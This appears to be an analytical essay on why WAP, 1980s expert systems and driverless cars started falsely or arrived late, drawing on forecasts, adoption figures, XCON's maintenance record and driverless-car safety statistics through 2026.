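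Slowness also cost users money. BT Cellnet charged 10 pence a minute and Orange 5, so a weather forecast that took 115 seconds cost a BT Cellnet customer about 19 pence. One participant worked out that it would be cheaper to buy a newspaper and throw away everything except the television listings. Failed connections also cost money and were the most common complaint. One evening a participant tried six services, including the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian*, and could not access any of them. Participants had little trouble with the handsets, so Ramsay and Nielsen concluded that a better phone design would not solve the problem.

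At the end of the week, 70 percent said they would not want a WAP phone within a year, but only 20 percent ruled one out within three years. Nielsen Norman Group (2000) misreported the second figure in its press release as the share who did want one. *Mildly irritating* (Ramsay and Huntington, 2001), the journal version, confirms that the 20 percent were negative answers. A sample of 20 is too small for precise percentages, and people often misjudge what they will buy. But these participants were already interested in WAP and received a lesson that ordinary buyers did not, so their answers were probably more favorable to WAP than ordinary buyers' would have been.

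Ramsay and Nielsen noted that the web had shown many of the same faults in 1994, three years before its use exploded. Nokia repeated the comparison in a press release, *WAP usability resembles that of early Web, says Jakob Nielsen* (2000). The comparison is fair, so poor usability alone cannot identify a false start. Forrester also treated the year of disappointing use as temporary. Its autumn 2000 report, *Beyond Today’s WAP Backlash, Europe’s Mobile Internet Will Flourish By 2005*, blamed weak networks and services, not the WAP standard, and raised the forecast for mobile internet use from a third of Europeans by 2004 to 54 percent by 2005.

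### What Japan did differently

NTT DoCoMo, Japan's largest mobile operator, launched i-mode in February 1999, according to Funk's *Solving the Startup Problem in Western Mobile Internet Markets* and to Ramsay and Nielsen. The ITU gives the date as 22 February 2000, which cannot be right, because the Japanese government was already counting millions of mobile internet users in December 1999.

Unlike European WAP, i-mode sent data in packets, small bundles that travel separately, so a phone could stay connected and customers paid for the data they received. A 128-byte packet cost about 0.3 US cents. A thousand-character page would take eight packets and cost 2.4 cents, while the 115-second weather search in London cost about 27 cents at BT Cellnet's rate. i-mode customers also paid about 3 dollars a month for access.

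DoCoMo also collected money for publishers. Sites on its official menu could charge 100 to 300 yen a month (about 1 to 3 dollars) through the customer's phone bill, and DoCoMo passed on 91 percent of it. Horoscopes and screen savers sold for too little to be worth a credit card payment, but publishers could make a business of selling them through the phone bill. DoCoMo had 67 content providers at launch, many of them banks. By September 1999 the number had tripled, and the share offering entertainment had risen from 9 percent to more than half.

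The third feature was cheap email that arrived automatically, made the phone beep and could contain a link to a page. Email made up about 40 percent of early i-mode traffic.

The strongest evidence of demand is the trouble people took to use the service. In June 1999 Giga Networks began selling music scores for ringtones. Phones could not yet download them, so customers copied the notes onto paper and typed them in on the keypad. By the end of September more than 150,000 people were paying for this, over a tenth of all i-mode subscribers. Manufacturers then built phones that could download the tunes.

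Total subscriptions to DoCoMo's i-mode and its two rivals, KDDI's EZweb and J-Phone's J-Sky, rose from 3.7 million in December 1999 to 26.9 million a year later, according to Japan's Ministry of Home Management, Public Affairs, Posts and Telecommunications (2002). They reached 34.6 million in March 2001, about 9 percent short of the 38 million the government had expected by then, according to RCR Wireless' *Japanese mobile Internet users to reach 38 million by March 2001*. Even a real arrival can therefore fall short of a forecast. DoCoMo's forecast for i-mode, however, was too low. In Internet News' *Mobile Net Access Dominates Japanese Market* (2000), a manager expected 10 million users by December 2000 and 20 million a year later. I-mode had 15.4 million by the end of that November, according to Japan's Telecommunications Carriers' Association (2000), and passed 20 million around February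 2001.

### Testing the explanations

Funk's data count against the view of many Western commentators that i-mode succeeded because of Japanese culture, above all long train journeys and low use of home computers. In 1999 about 21 percent of people in Japan used the internet on a computer, compared with 19 percent in Europe. i-mode also did well in rural Japan, where most people drive to work. Text messaging in Europe took off first in Scandinavia, which had the continent's highest computer internet use. By 2003 Europeans were spending more per subscriber on messages than the Japanese, so they evidently wanted to do more with their phones than talk.

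Khare blamed the protocol, and i-mode partly supports his explanation, because DoCoMo had chosen compact HTML, one of the alternatives he mentioned. Anyone who could make a web page could make an i-mode page. But EZweb, which KDDI launched in April 1999 with its own form of WAP, is a strong counterexample. It grew little until KDDI introduced packet billing that December and payment through the phone bill in April 2000. It had 4.6 million subscribers by November 2000 and 6.1 million by the following February, according to *Japanese browser-phone users exceed 30 million* (Gregson, 2001). The ITU probably left EZweb out of its count of under 5 million WAP users, because EZweb alone would account for nearly all of them.

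A related technology could therefore attract millions of people when the terms were right. EZweb does not show which terms mattered most, because KDDI changed its billing and its payment system within four months of each other, while i-mode's success was making the idea familiar. KDDI also controlled its handsets. Japanese operators had always told manufacturers what to build, so a page looked the same on every phone an operator sold. European operators mostly sold general-purpose phones designed by Nokia, Ericsson and others, whose browsers behaved differently from one another.

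Network speed explains less than Forrester thought. i-mode's first phones received data at 9.6 kilobits a second, about the same as WAP phones on GSM. i-mode's constant connection saved customers the wait and expense of a call, but that advantage depended on network design and pricing as much as speed.

European operators also targeted the wrong customers. They expected business people to use phones for banking and travel, so they saw no need for a way to collect small payments for entertainment. No Western operator had one until the second half of 2002.

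KPN Mobile then tried to bring i-mode itself to Europe. It launched the service in Germany and the Netherlands in April 2002 and promised more than 600,000 customers by the end of the year. By August it had 100,000, according to *European i-mode adoption disappoints* (Gregson, 2002). It was adding about 25,000 a month but needed 100,000 to meet its target. Growth was not slow for lack of outside developers, since KPN estimated that the two countries already had more than 7,000 independent i-mode sites.

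Funk attributes this to a shortage of competitive phones, which is a better explanation than culture. DoCoMo's Japanese phones did not work on European networks, and manufacturers had little interest in making special models for a few small operators. European i-mode customers could choose from two phones at the end of 2003 and four a year later, all less advanced than rival operators' phones. Vodafone was large enough to order its own phones. Its Vodafone Live! service, launched in late 2002 with entertainment and payment through the phone bill, had more than 15 million subscribers outside Japan by the end of 2004. That was only slightly more than a tenth of Vodafone's customers there, so a Japanese-style package helped but did not produce growth on the Japanese scale.

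Funk's account fits the evidence better than any single-cause explanation. Mobile internet needed affordable pricing, content people wanted, a way to pay for that content, and phones that displayed it properly, and a service could stall if any one of these was missing. But his conclusions are based on a handful of companies and cannot show how much each factor contributed.

### How mobile internet finally came to Europe

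In 2002 Forrester's *Only 20 Percent Of European Mobile Users Will Adopt Next-Generation* reported a survey of 22,638 people in seven European countries. WAP phone ownership had reached 23 percent, but only 3 percent of mobile users used WAP. Mobile commerce fell far short of IDC's 37.7 billion dollars. Funk estimates that in 2003 Western Europeans spent less than 100 million dollars on goods bought by phone, less than 100 million on services, and 2 billion on ringtones and other entertainment.

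Faster third-generation networks spread in 2004, but Forrester still expected in *3G Will Become The Dominant Technology For Mobile Phones* that mobile internet use in Europe would remain sluggish. MarkJ's *West European Mobile Internet Usage to Grow* (2008) reports that in March 2008 Forrester forecast 125 million regular users in Western Europe by 2013, triple the number at the time. That implies about 42 million users in 2008. Forrester had once forecast 219 million for 2004, and although that forecast covered a larger area, the difference in area cannot account for so wide a gap.

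By then phones and data pricing had changed. Apple's iPhone, which went on sale in 2007, had a large touch screen and a browser that showed ordinary web pages. An app store followed in 2008, and operators increasingly sold data for a flat monthly fee. When Nielsen Norman Group repeated its mobile tests in 2009, participants completed only 59 percent of tasks, but the one iPhone user found the weather in 18 seconds, according to MediaPost's *The Misery of the Mobile Web*.

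Phones had become ordinary computers on the internet, as Khare had recommended, and the change came from outside the phone industry. Funk had suggested that Western operators might not open up until new entrants or governments forced them to. Still, most of WAP's critics predicted poorly what would replace it. Nielsen Norman Group expected mobile internet to gain momentum by 2003, several years too early. Meta Group's Jack Gold said in 2001 that a mobile phone would never replace a handheld computer.

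### What the signals showed in 2000

| Signal | WAP in Europe | Mobile internet in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat use | Weak. D2's average WAP customer used it for under a minute a day. | Probably strong. Subscriptions rose sevenfold in a year, but the ministry did not count how many subscribers were active. |
| Paid expansion | Weak. Customers paid for waiting and failed calls, and publishers had no easy way to charge. | Strong. Subscribers paid monthly fees and then bought ringtones, screen savers and horoscopes. |
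| Reduced supervision | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Work outside the showcase | Weak. Pages made for one phone often worked badly on another, and connections failed in ordinary use. | Strong within Japan. By September 2000 more than half of i-mode traffic went to sites outside DoCoMo's official menu. |
| Outside building | Looked strong. There were about 10,000 WAP sites in 95 countries. | Strong. By early 2001 there were about 40,000 independent i-mode sites. |

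Other companies' plans to build sites for WAP were a misleading sign of its prospects. Ninety percent of the 50 e-commerce executives whom Forrester interviewed in 1999 planned sites for mobile phones, but they expected to spend only $87,000 a year on them, about 6 percent of a typical site's budget. A company could afford to spend that much just in case WAP succeeded. In Japan, outside publishers could already see customers paying.

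The Japanese evidence on paid expansion also needs some caution. In the mid-1990s, operators paid shops more than 70,000 yen (580 dollars) for each new subscriber, so customers did not pay the full price of their handsets. The data service itself looked profitable, though, since i-mode brought in two to five times as much revenue per byte as voice calls.

Most of the evidence against WAP was public by the end of 2000. D2's figure appeared in September, at about the time Forrester raised its forecast to 54 percent of Europeans. The London study came out at the end of November, five days before Nokia moved up its predicted date for web phones to outnumber computers.

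## Why did the expert systems of the 1980s fade?

Expert systems are a harder case than WAP because some of them clearly worked. Firms used them to configure computers, find faults in disk drives and assess farm loans, and a few saved a lot of money. But by the early 1990s, many companies selling the technology had failed, and users had abandoned most of the early systems.

### How the rules worked

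An expert system consists of if-then rules, which engineers write after interviewing human specialists, and an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to the facts of a case. The engine finds a rule that fits the facts, adds the result to them and repeats. Each result can make more rules fit, so short rules can form long chains of reasoning.

The best-known example, XCON, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American manufacturer. DEC's customers chose from hundreds of parts, and some orders lacked essential parts or combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors corrected each order and drew diagrams for the factory. After DEC failed several times to write an ordinary program for this job, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a rule-based one, originally called R1.

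This example of the method is invented and much simplified. A customer orders a disk drive, a multiplexer (a two-slot board that connects terminals), and a computer with four free slots for circuit boards. The program has four rules.

1. If an unchecked disk drive has no controller, add a controller (a three-slot board) and mark the drive as checked.
2. If a board has no place and a box has enough free slots, put the board there, taking the largest board first.
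3. If a board has no place and no box has enough free slots, add a box with six slots.
4. If a multiplexer has a place but no sockets, reserve space for sockets on the cabinet's panel.

XCON grouped its rules by subtask, so rule 1, which completes the order, runs first and adds a controller. Rule 2 puts the controller in the first box, leaving one free slot. The multiplexer needs two, so rule 3 adds a second box and rule 2 puts the multiplexer in it. Rule 4 reserves the sockets. No more rules apply, so the job is finished, and the order has grown from three items to five.

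Nobody had to write down XCON's sequence of steps in advance. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) reports that a real order had about 90 components and took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step. XCON had enough rules to choose correctly each time, so it never had to undo a placement.

Now suppose DEC introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 will add an unneeded controller without warning. An engineer can correct this by adding a fifth rule with all of rule 1's conditions, plus the condition that the drive has its own controller. The new rule only marks the drive as checked. When both rules fit, XCON's engine applies the more specific one, so the engineer doesn't have to change rule 1. Exceptions like this were easy to add, but someone had to notice that each one was needed.

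### XCON's record

In the autumn of 1979, DEC ran XCON on 50 recent orders, and six experts checked the results. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details finer than DEC's own staff normally worked out. Regular use began in January 1980. The technical editor who had configured the computers became XCON's supervisor and checked its diagrams before passing them to the technicians.

From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly into five kinds. XCON was not at fault in two of these, because somebody had entered the order wrongly or the complaint was mistaken. The other three kinds imply faults in about 24 percent of orders, the same rate as in the test. This still disturbed many people at DEC, who had expected XCON to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly by then.

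The number of rules grew quickly. The counts below come from McDermott; from *R1 And Beyond* (1984), by Polit, a DEC engineer; and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway and colleagues, 1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that DEC tested |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite that removed redundant rules |
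| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of DEC's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covered all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Shortly before its replacement by a new version |

By 1987, about half of XCON's rules changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. Soloway and colleagues describe its performance as satisfactory but say it was becoming harder to change. DEC had developed a new rule language, RIME, and was writing XCON's successor in it.

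Some changes to XCON corrected errors, while others met demands that nobody had foreseen. McDermott had designed XCON to add the missing parts to incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of all orders. In July 1980 a plant manager complained about this feature. The factory preferred to assemble what it could from an incomplete order while somebody asked the customer about the rest, and XCON's diagrams were useless for that. The change took about 50 rules.

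DEC set up a group of 12 to look after XCON in its first year: a manager, three people collecting data on components, five maintaining the rules and three working out how other departments could use the program. The maintainers needed about three months to learn the rule language. According to Polit, DEC needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over maintenance, which he thought was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later trained maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

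By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated 25 million dollars a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*. The savings figure is widely repeated and probably comes from DEC itself, so it deserves some caution. Even if the support group had grown tenfold, to 120 people at 100,000 dollars each, it would still have cost only about half the estimated savings. XCON was a success for DEC, but few other systems matched it.

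### Forecasts and spending

According to *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a Time article from about 1987, XCON was for several years the only commercial expert system by which other companies could judge the technology. By the time of the article, IBM was running 50 systems and expected the number to double each year for the next few years. The chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. DEC had combined its scattered projects in an AI Technology Center.

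Governments also spent money on AI. According to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, Japan began the Fifth Generation project in 1981, in which the state, universities and industry were to make AI a reality by 1992. Britain responded with the Alvey programme in 1983. That year Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned Americans of Japan's challenge and helped direct money into AI. Feigenbaum had a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded the expert system companies Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Japan's project fell short of its goals, and the fears it had raised proved unfounded.

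In 1986, forecasts of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million, so the lowest of these forecasts was about five times the actual figure and the highest about 30 times.

Forecasts for a single year also missed, though by less. The trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies* forecast that American firms would buy 7,000 mid-priced tools for building expert systems in 1989, and they bought about 4,500. It also forecast sales of 400 mainframe tools, and vendors sold about 237. Tool vendors' product income still rose from 67.5 million dollars in 1988 to 80.5 million in 1989, according to Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), the newsletter's annual review. The review concluded that "the AI winter is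 over" and named Aion and AI Corp, which agreed to merge in 1992, as the best-placed vendors.

Estimates of how many systems firms used differ widely. Cutter Information Corp. counted several hundred large or mid-sized systems at work in early 1990 and several thousand smaller ones. Phillips writes that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s were ever deployed. The estimates differ partly because Phillips studied the start-ups, many of whose tools required scarce Lisp programmers and extensive custom work, while Cutter's newsletter also counted small programs that staff had written on personal computers. The newsletter may have been too generous because it sold subscriptions to managers of expert systems. But Phillips's "very few" is too harsh, since *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 business systems in use, nearly all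 in papers from 1986 or later.

### What became of the first systems

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, measured how long commercial expert systems lasted by using a telephone survey to trace an important subset of those catalogued in 1987. By 1992 firms had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, and about a third were still thriving. If the loss rate was constant, roughly one in five of the remaining systems dropped out each year.

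Most of the abandoned systems had met their technical and economic aims. Gill found that the most important causes of abandonment were managerial: users did not accept the system, the firm could not keep its developers, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed.

The catalogue listed systems that somebody had reported as successes, so the survival rate for all the expert systems that firms started was probably below a third. But firms also replace ordinary software, and without a comparable figure for other programs of 1987, it is hard to say how unusual these losses were. People explaining years later why a project ended may also remember office politics better than error rates.

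### The Lisp machine collapse

The most dramatic failure was in hardware. AI researchers liked the programming language Lisp because it suited quick experiments and programs that manipulate other programs, but it ran slowly on the computers of the 1970s, so researchers at a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a computer for it. In 1980 people from that laboratory founded two rival firms to sell such machines, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics.

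LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each. Texas Instruments and Xerox joined the market, and in 1985 Texas Instruments won a three-year order worth $42 million from the computer maker Sperry. Phillips puts the total market at $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986, with Symbolics holding 58 percent. The two totals come from different sources, so growth may have been less steep.

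In November 1985 LMI raised 18.1 million dollars from investors, although it had not made a profit since 1980. It filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. By then almost everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one, and the price of a Symbolics machine fell from 140,000 to 40,000 dollars in six years. Workstations from Sun Microsystems could run Lisp at about half the cost. Symbolics' machines were much better to work on, but many customers did not need a better machine. Symbolics laid off staff but still had the ten-year office leases it had signed in 1986, when it expected to grow. It filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

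Makers of general-purpose chips improved them faster than a small firm could improve a specialised one. By 1999 an ordinary DEC computer could imitate a Symbolics machine at about the speed of the fastest chips Symbolics had made. Cuts in research money from DARPA, the American defence research agency, also hurt AI firms, many of which depended on government customers. Tom Knight, who helped design the original machine and joined Symbolics at its founding, blamed weak management but thought the company would probably have struggled even under better managers.

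### Weighing the explanations

Cheaper general computers explain the end of the Lisp machine, but they helped expert systems. Du Pont's head of AI credited affordable personal computers with the rapid growth in the company's systems. In the year that sales of Lisp-based tools barely grew, vendors' income from mainframe tools doubled to 22 million dollars. Nokia's research centre rewrote several of its Lisp programs in C or C++ for ordinary machines, according to *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002), a study of eight systems that the three had helped to build between 1986 and 1990.

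A second explanation is that the systems were brittle, failing on cases their rules did not cover. The invented disk drive above is an example, and XCON needed twice as many rules for special situations as for the basic task. At Nokia, a program for designing cables could not produce a wide enough range of structures, and without a graphical display, users could not easily correct its proposals by hand. Its use remained limited and mainly experimental. Gill's finding that most abandoned systems had met their technical aims weakens this explanation, though systems too brittle to be useful would seldom have reached his catalogue.

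A third reason is maintenance, which is closely related to brittleness because a firm can cure most brittleness if it keeps paying people to write rules. DEC could afford this because XCON handled almost every computer it sold. A firm with a few hundred cases a year needed trained staff just as much but had much less to gain. Nokia's developers found it fairly easy to build a prototype that held engineers' rules for designing radio circuits, but very hard to keep the rules up to date. Firms that now run AI agents similarly have to ask whether each agent is useful enough to justify the human upkeep it needs.

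The last explanation, that systems fell out of use when their champions left, directly fits two of Gill's causes, the loss of developers and changes in priorities. McDermott thought XCON had survived partly because, at each stage, a few people in a position to help believed in it. Nurminen and colleagues summarise a 1996 study of 130 Du Pont systems. Most were very small and built by one person, which suggests they were vulnerable when that person moved on. The same study found no link between managers' support and success, which counts against the idea that firms only needed more enthusiastic bosses.

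The best explanation for the abandoned systems seems to be that their upkeep depended on a few scarce people. This accounts for three of Gill's four causes. It also explains why XCON survived, since DEC turned the work of a few enthusiasts into a permanent department with its own training course. It does not explain every case, however. For example, Nokia's program for configuring telephone exchanges handled several hundred deliveries, but the company retired it around 1997 because the fixed-line business had shrunk.

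### What survived

The inference engine, the central technology of expert systems, is still in use. Programmers now call it a rules engine, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, a blog by a veteran of the software industry. Banks and insurers use rules engines to apply their lending and claims policies, so that staff can change a rule without rewriting the whole program. An early example was MATIAS, which a Finnish bank used to assess farm loans. Most of its few thousand rules came from written policies and regulations, so its builders did not have to get those from a specialist.

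Some companies survived by selling a solution to one problem. When LMI was failing, the team behind its process-control software left to found Gensym, which by 1999 had more than 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million. A Nokia program for designing industrial plants became the product of an independent company.

Such survivors are easy to undercount because successful programs tended to lose the AI label. Phillips's thesis takes its title from a remark to this effect, and Cutter Information Corp. predicted in 1990 that the term "expert systems" would disappear within the year.

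The expert system that forecasters described in 1986 was a false start, although rules engines are a real arrival, since firms rely on them for ordinary work. Forecasters had expected firms to capture the judgment of scarce specialists and sell it as a multibillion-dollar product by 1990. Rules engines are narrower tools that mostly apply policies a firm has already written down. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a later survey of British organisations, found that they made very little use of the technology and often gave it routine work. In the terms used for mobile internet, expert systems arrived later in another form, but without much of what was originally promised.

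### The signals around 1985

| Signal | What an observer could see around 1985 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat use | Strong at DEC, which had made XCON part of its manufacturing process. Unknown elsewhere, because few systems had run for long. | About a third of the systems in Gill's study were still thriving in 1992. |
| Paid expansion | Looked strong. Sales of Lisp machines were rising, though LMI was losing money and research agencies were large customers. | The Lisp machine market collapsed from 1987. Tool sales grew, but far more slowly than forecast. |
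| Reduced supervision | Mixed. XCON made fewer errors than in 1980, but its rules had more than tripled and DEC was training more people to maintain them. | By 1987 half of XCON's rules changed every year. |
| Work outside the showcase | Weak. XCON was almost the only proven commercial case, and each new line of computers required new rules. | Thousands of small systems appeared, many of them for routine tasks. |
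| Outside building | Looked strong. Venture capitalists, Texas Instruments and other large firms were investing in AI start-ups. | Many of the start-ups failed or became consultancies. |

Growing sales misled observers because most vendors sold tools for building expert systems. A company that bought a Lisp machine or a set of software tools still had to find out whether it could build something useful, and many buyers of Symbolics machines did not know what to do with them. An observer in 1985 would have learned more by asking how many customers had a finished system in daily use, and how many people each customer employed to maintain it.

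## Why did driverless cars come years after the promised dates?

Driverless cars are the only one of the three false starts that later arrived in roughly the form firms had promised. Between 2012 and 2019, executives named dates from 2017 to 2021 and missed all of them. By November 2026 Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, was giving more than half a million paid rides a week in cars with nobody at the wheel. The dates were wrong mainly because forecasters judged progress by ordinary driving, which software handled fairly well by the early 2010s. Most of the remaining work was on handling situations so rare that a test fleet seldom encountered them.

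### The promises

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened rides without a driver to the public in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several affordable autonomous models by 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance only |
| Ford, August 2016 | A ride-hailing fleet without steering wheels or pedals in 2021 | Ford stopped funding its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
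| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| General Motors, 2017 | A commercial driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
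| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for about a million trips a day | About 4,500 cars of all types in late 2026 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small paid service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in every car |

Google and GM were each about three years late with their driverless cars, and Ford, Lyft and Nissan never delivered theirs. The best forecast of the period came from Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's project. He said in March 2016 that the wait might be three years or thirty, and that both were partly right because the cars would reach easy places long before hard ones.

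### What a driverless car has to do

A driverless car finds the objects around it with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Its software works out the car's position, usually with the help of a detailed map, and predicts where each object will go. It then plans a path, steers and brakes, repeating the whole process many times a second. The system must also detect conditions it can't handle and bring the car to a safe stop without help.

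Driver assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise are at level 2 on SAE's scale, because a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. Driverless cars such as Waymo's are at level 4, which means they do all the driving under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area. A mistake every thousand miles is tolerable at level 2 if the driver catches it, but at level 4 there is no driver to catch it.

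A made-up example shows why rare situations take so long to encounter. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each comes up once in 10 million miles on average. A car then runs into an odd situation about every 1,000 miles. A ten-mile demonstration has a 99 percent chance of including none. After m million miles, the share of kinds that the fleet has never encountered is e^(−m/10).

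| Fleet's total miles | Kinds never encountered | Average distance between new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 88 percent | 1,100 miles |
| 10 million | 37 percent | 2,700 miles |
| 30 million | 5 percent | 20,000 miles |
| 50 million | 0.7 percent | 150,000 miles |

In early 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles, and Waymo reached 10 million in October 2018. The example overstates the difficulty in one way, since software can often handle a situation it has never encountered, and engineers can simulate many more. But it also understates the difficulty, because some odd situations are rarer than others. A fleet finds the more common ones first, and the rest take longer and longer to turn up.

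In 2026, Waymo was still finding situations its cars handled badly. They drove onto flooded roads, stopped at junctions during a power cut and got stuck at railway crossings. Between 1 October and 6 November, they drove into closed freeway lanes eight times (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The fleet was probably driving around 5 million miles a week, so this happened about once in 3 million miles. Nobody was hurt, but it happened often enough for California to ban Waymo from its freeways.

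### How many miles would prove a lower death rate?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it killed fewer people per mile than human drivers do. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet has a death rate of F per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, or about e^(−Fn). To be 95 percent confident that a fleet's rate is below the human one, n must be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a death. This gives n = 3.0 / F, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

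Measuring the death rate is much harder than showing that it is below a limit. The random error in a count of k deaths is about √k, so an estimate within 20 percent of the truth requires 1.96 / √k = 0.2, or about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years. A post in an engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that a firm could use more cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, it would take 14 years, but the firm would have to put 100,000 unproven cars on the road to gather the proof.

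Waymo's fleet has now reached these distances. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, and probably about 380 million by early December. But in 2025 at least two people died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo, and in both cases another road user had run into the Waymo. Each death raises the distance required, to 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. The human death rate has also changed. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the two-death requirement to 470 million miles. Either way, Waymo had not yet driven far enough to prove a lower death rate by this test. Leaving out the two deaths because others caused them would be unfair unless the human figure also left out deaths involving blameless drivers.

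Injuries are a quicker test of safety than deaths because they are more common. Waymo estimates that, per million miles, human drivers on the same streets have 0.21 crashes that kill or seriously injure somebody. At that rate, 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that driverless cars have fewer of them. Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, and that gap is much too large to be luck.

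### From desert races to taxis

In 2004, DARPA offered a million dollars to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best one got a little over seven miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed a 60-mile race with other traffic on a disused air base. This fast progress made it seem that driverless cars would arrive soon, but the 2007 course had no pedestrians, and DARPA had decided in advance what could happen on it.

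Google hired leaders of the winning teams and started its driverless car project in 2009. In November 2017 the project, by then called Waymo, began testing cars with an empty driver's seat in a Phoenix suburb with wide streets and mostly dry weather. It opened a paid service there a year later, but safety drivers still rode in most of the cars. In 2020, when the public could finally ride without one, Waymo's driverless cars covered only 74,000 miles, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

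Other developers were further behind. In October 2018, when California gave Waymo the state's first permit to test without a safety driver, 60 other firms had permits to test with one (Coren, 2018, *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*). In March of that year, an Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

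Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and a later one involving Cruise were enough to shut down the two programmes. That slightly oversimplifies Uber's case. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 and sold the unit two years later, when it was also trying to reduce heavy losses.

Argo AI closed without any such crash. It began running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin in May 2022, but its main backers, Ford and Volkswagen, stopped funding it that October. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

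Cruise got further. In September 2021 the California DMV (2021), which licenses driverless cars in the state, gave Cruise and Waymo permits to charge the public. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented what happened. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it ended the taxi business in December 2024.

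### The position at the end of 2026

Waymo was giving more than 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*), 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. In November 2026 a spokesperson still said only "over half a million", according to FutureSearch, an automated forecasting service, which estimated the true number at 550,000 to 700,000. That February, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana had said she expected a million by the end of the year, according to Sherwood News, a date Waymo will almost certainly miss too.

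California publishes firmer numbers. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). It gave 3 percent fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, although its cars drove 18 percent more miles. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of those miles.

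Waymo had 4,488 cars and served 15 cities (Rivers and Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but coverage is thin in some of them. Bloomberg estimated that about 70 percent of the fleet was in the San Francisco area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, while Houston and Orlando had only about 50 cars each (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). Freeway rides, which Waymo had offered in five areas, are suspended everywhere. California requires proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it allows them back on freeways.

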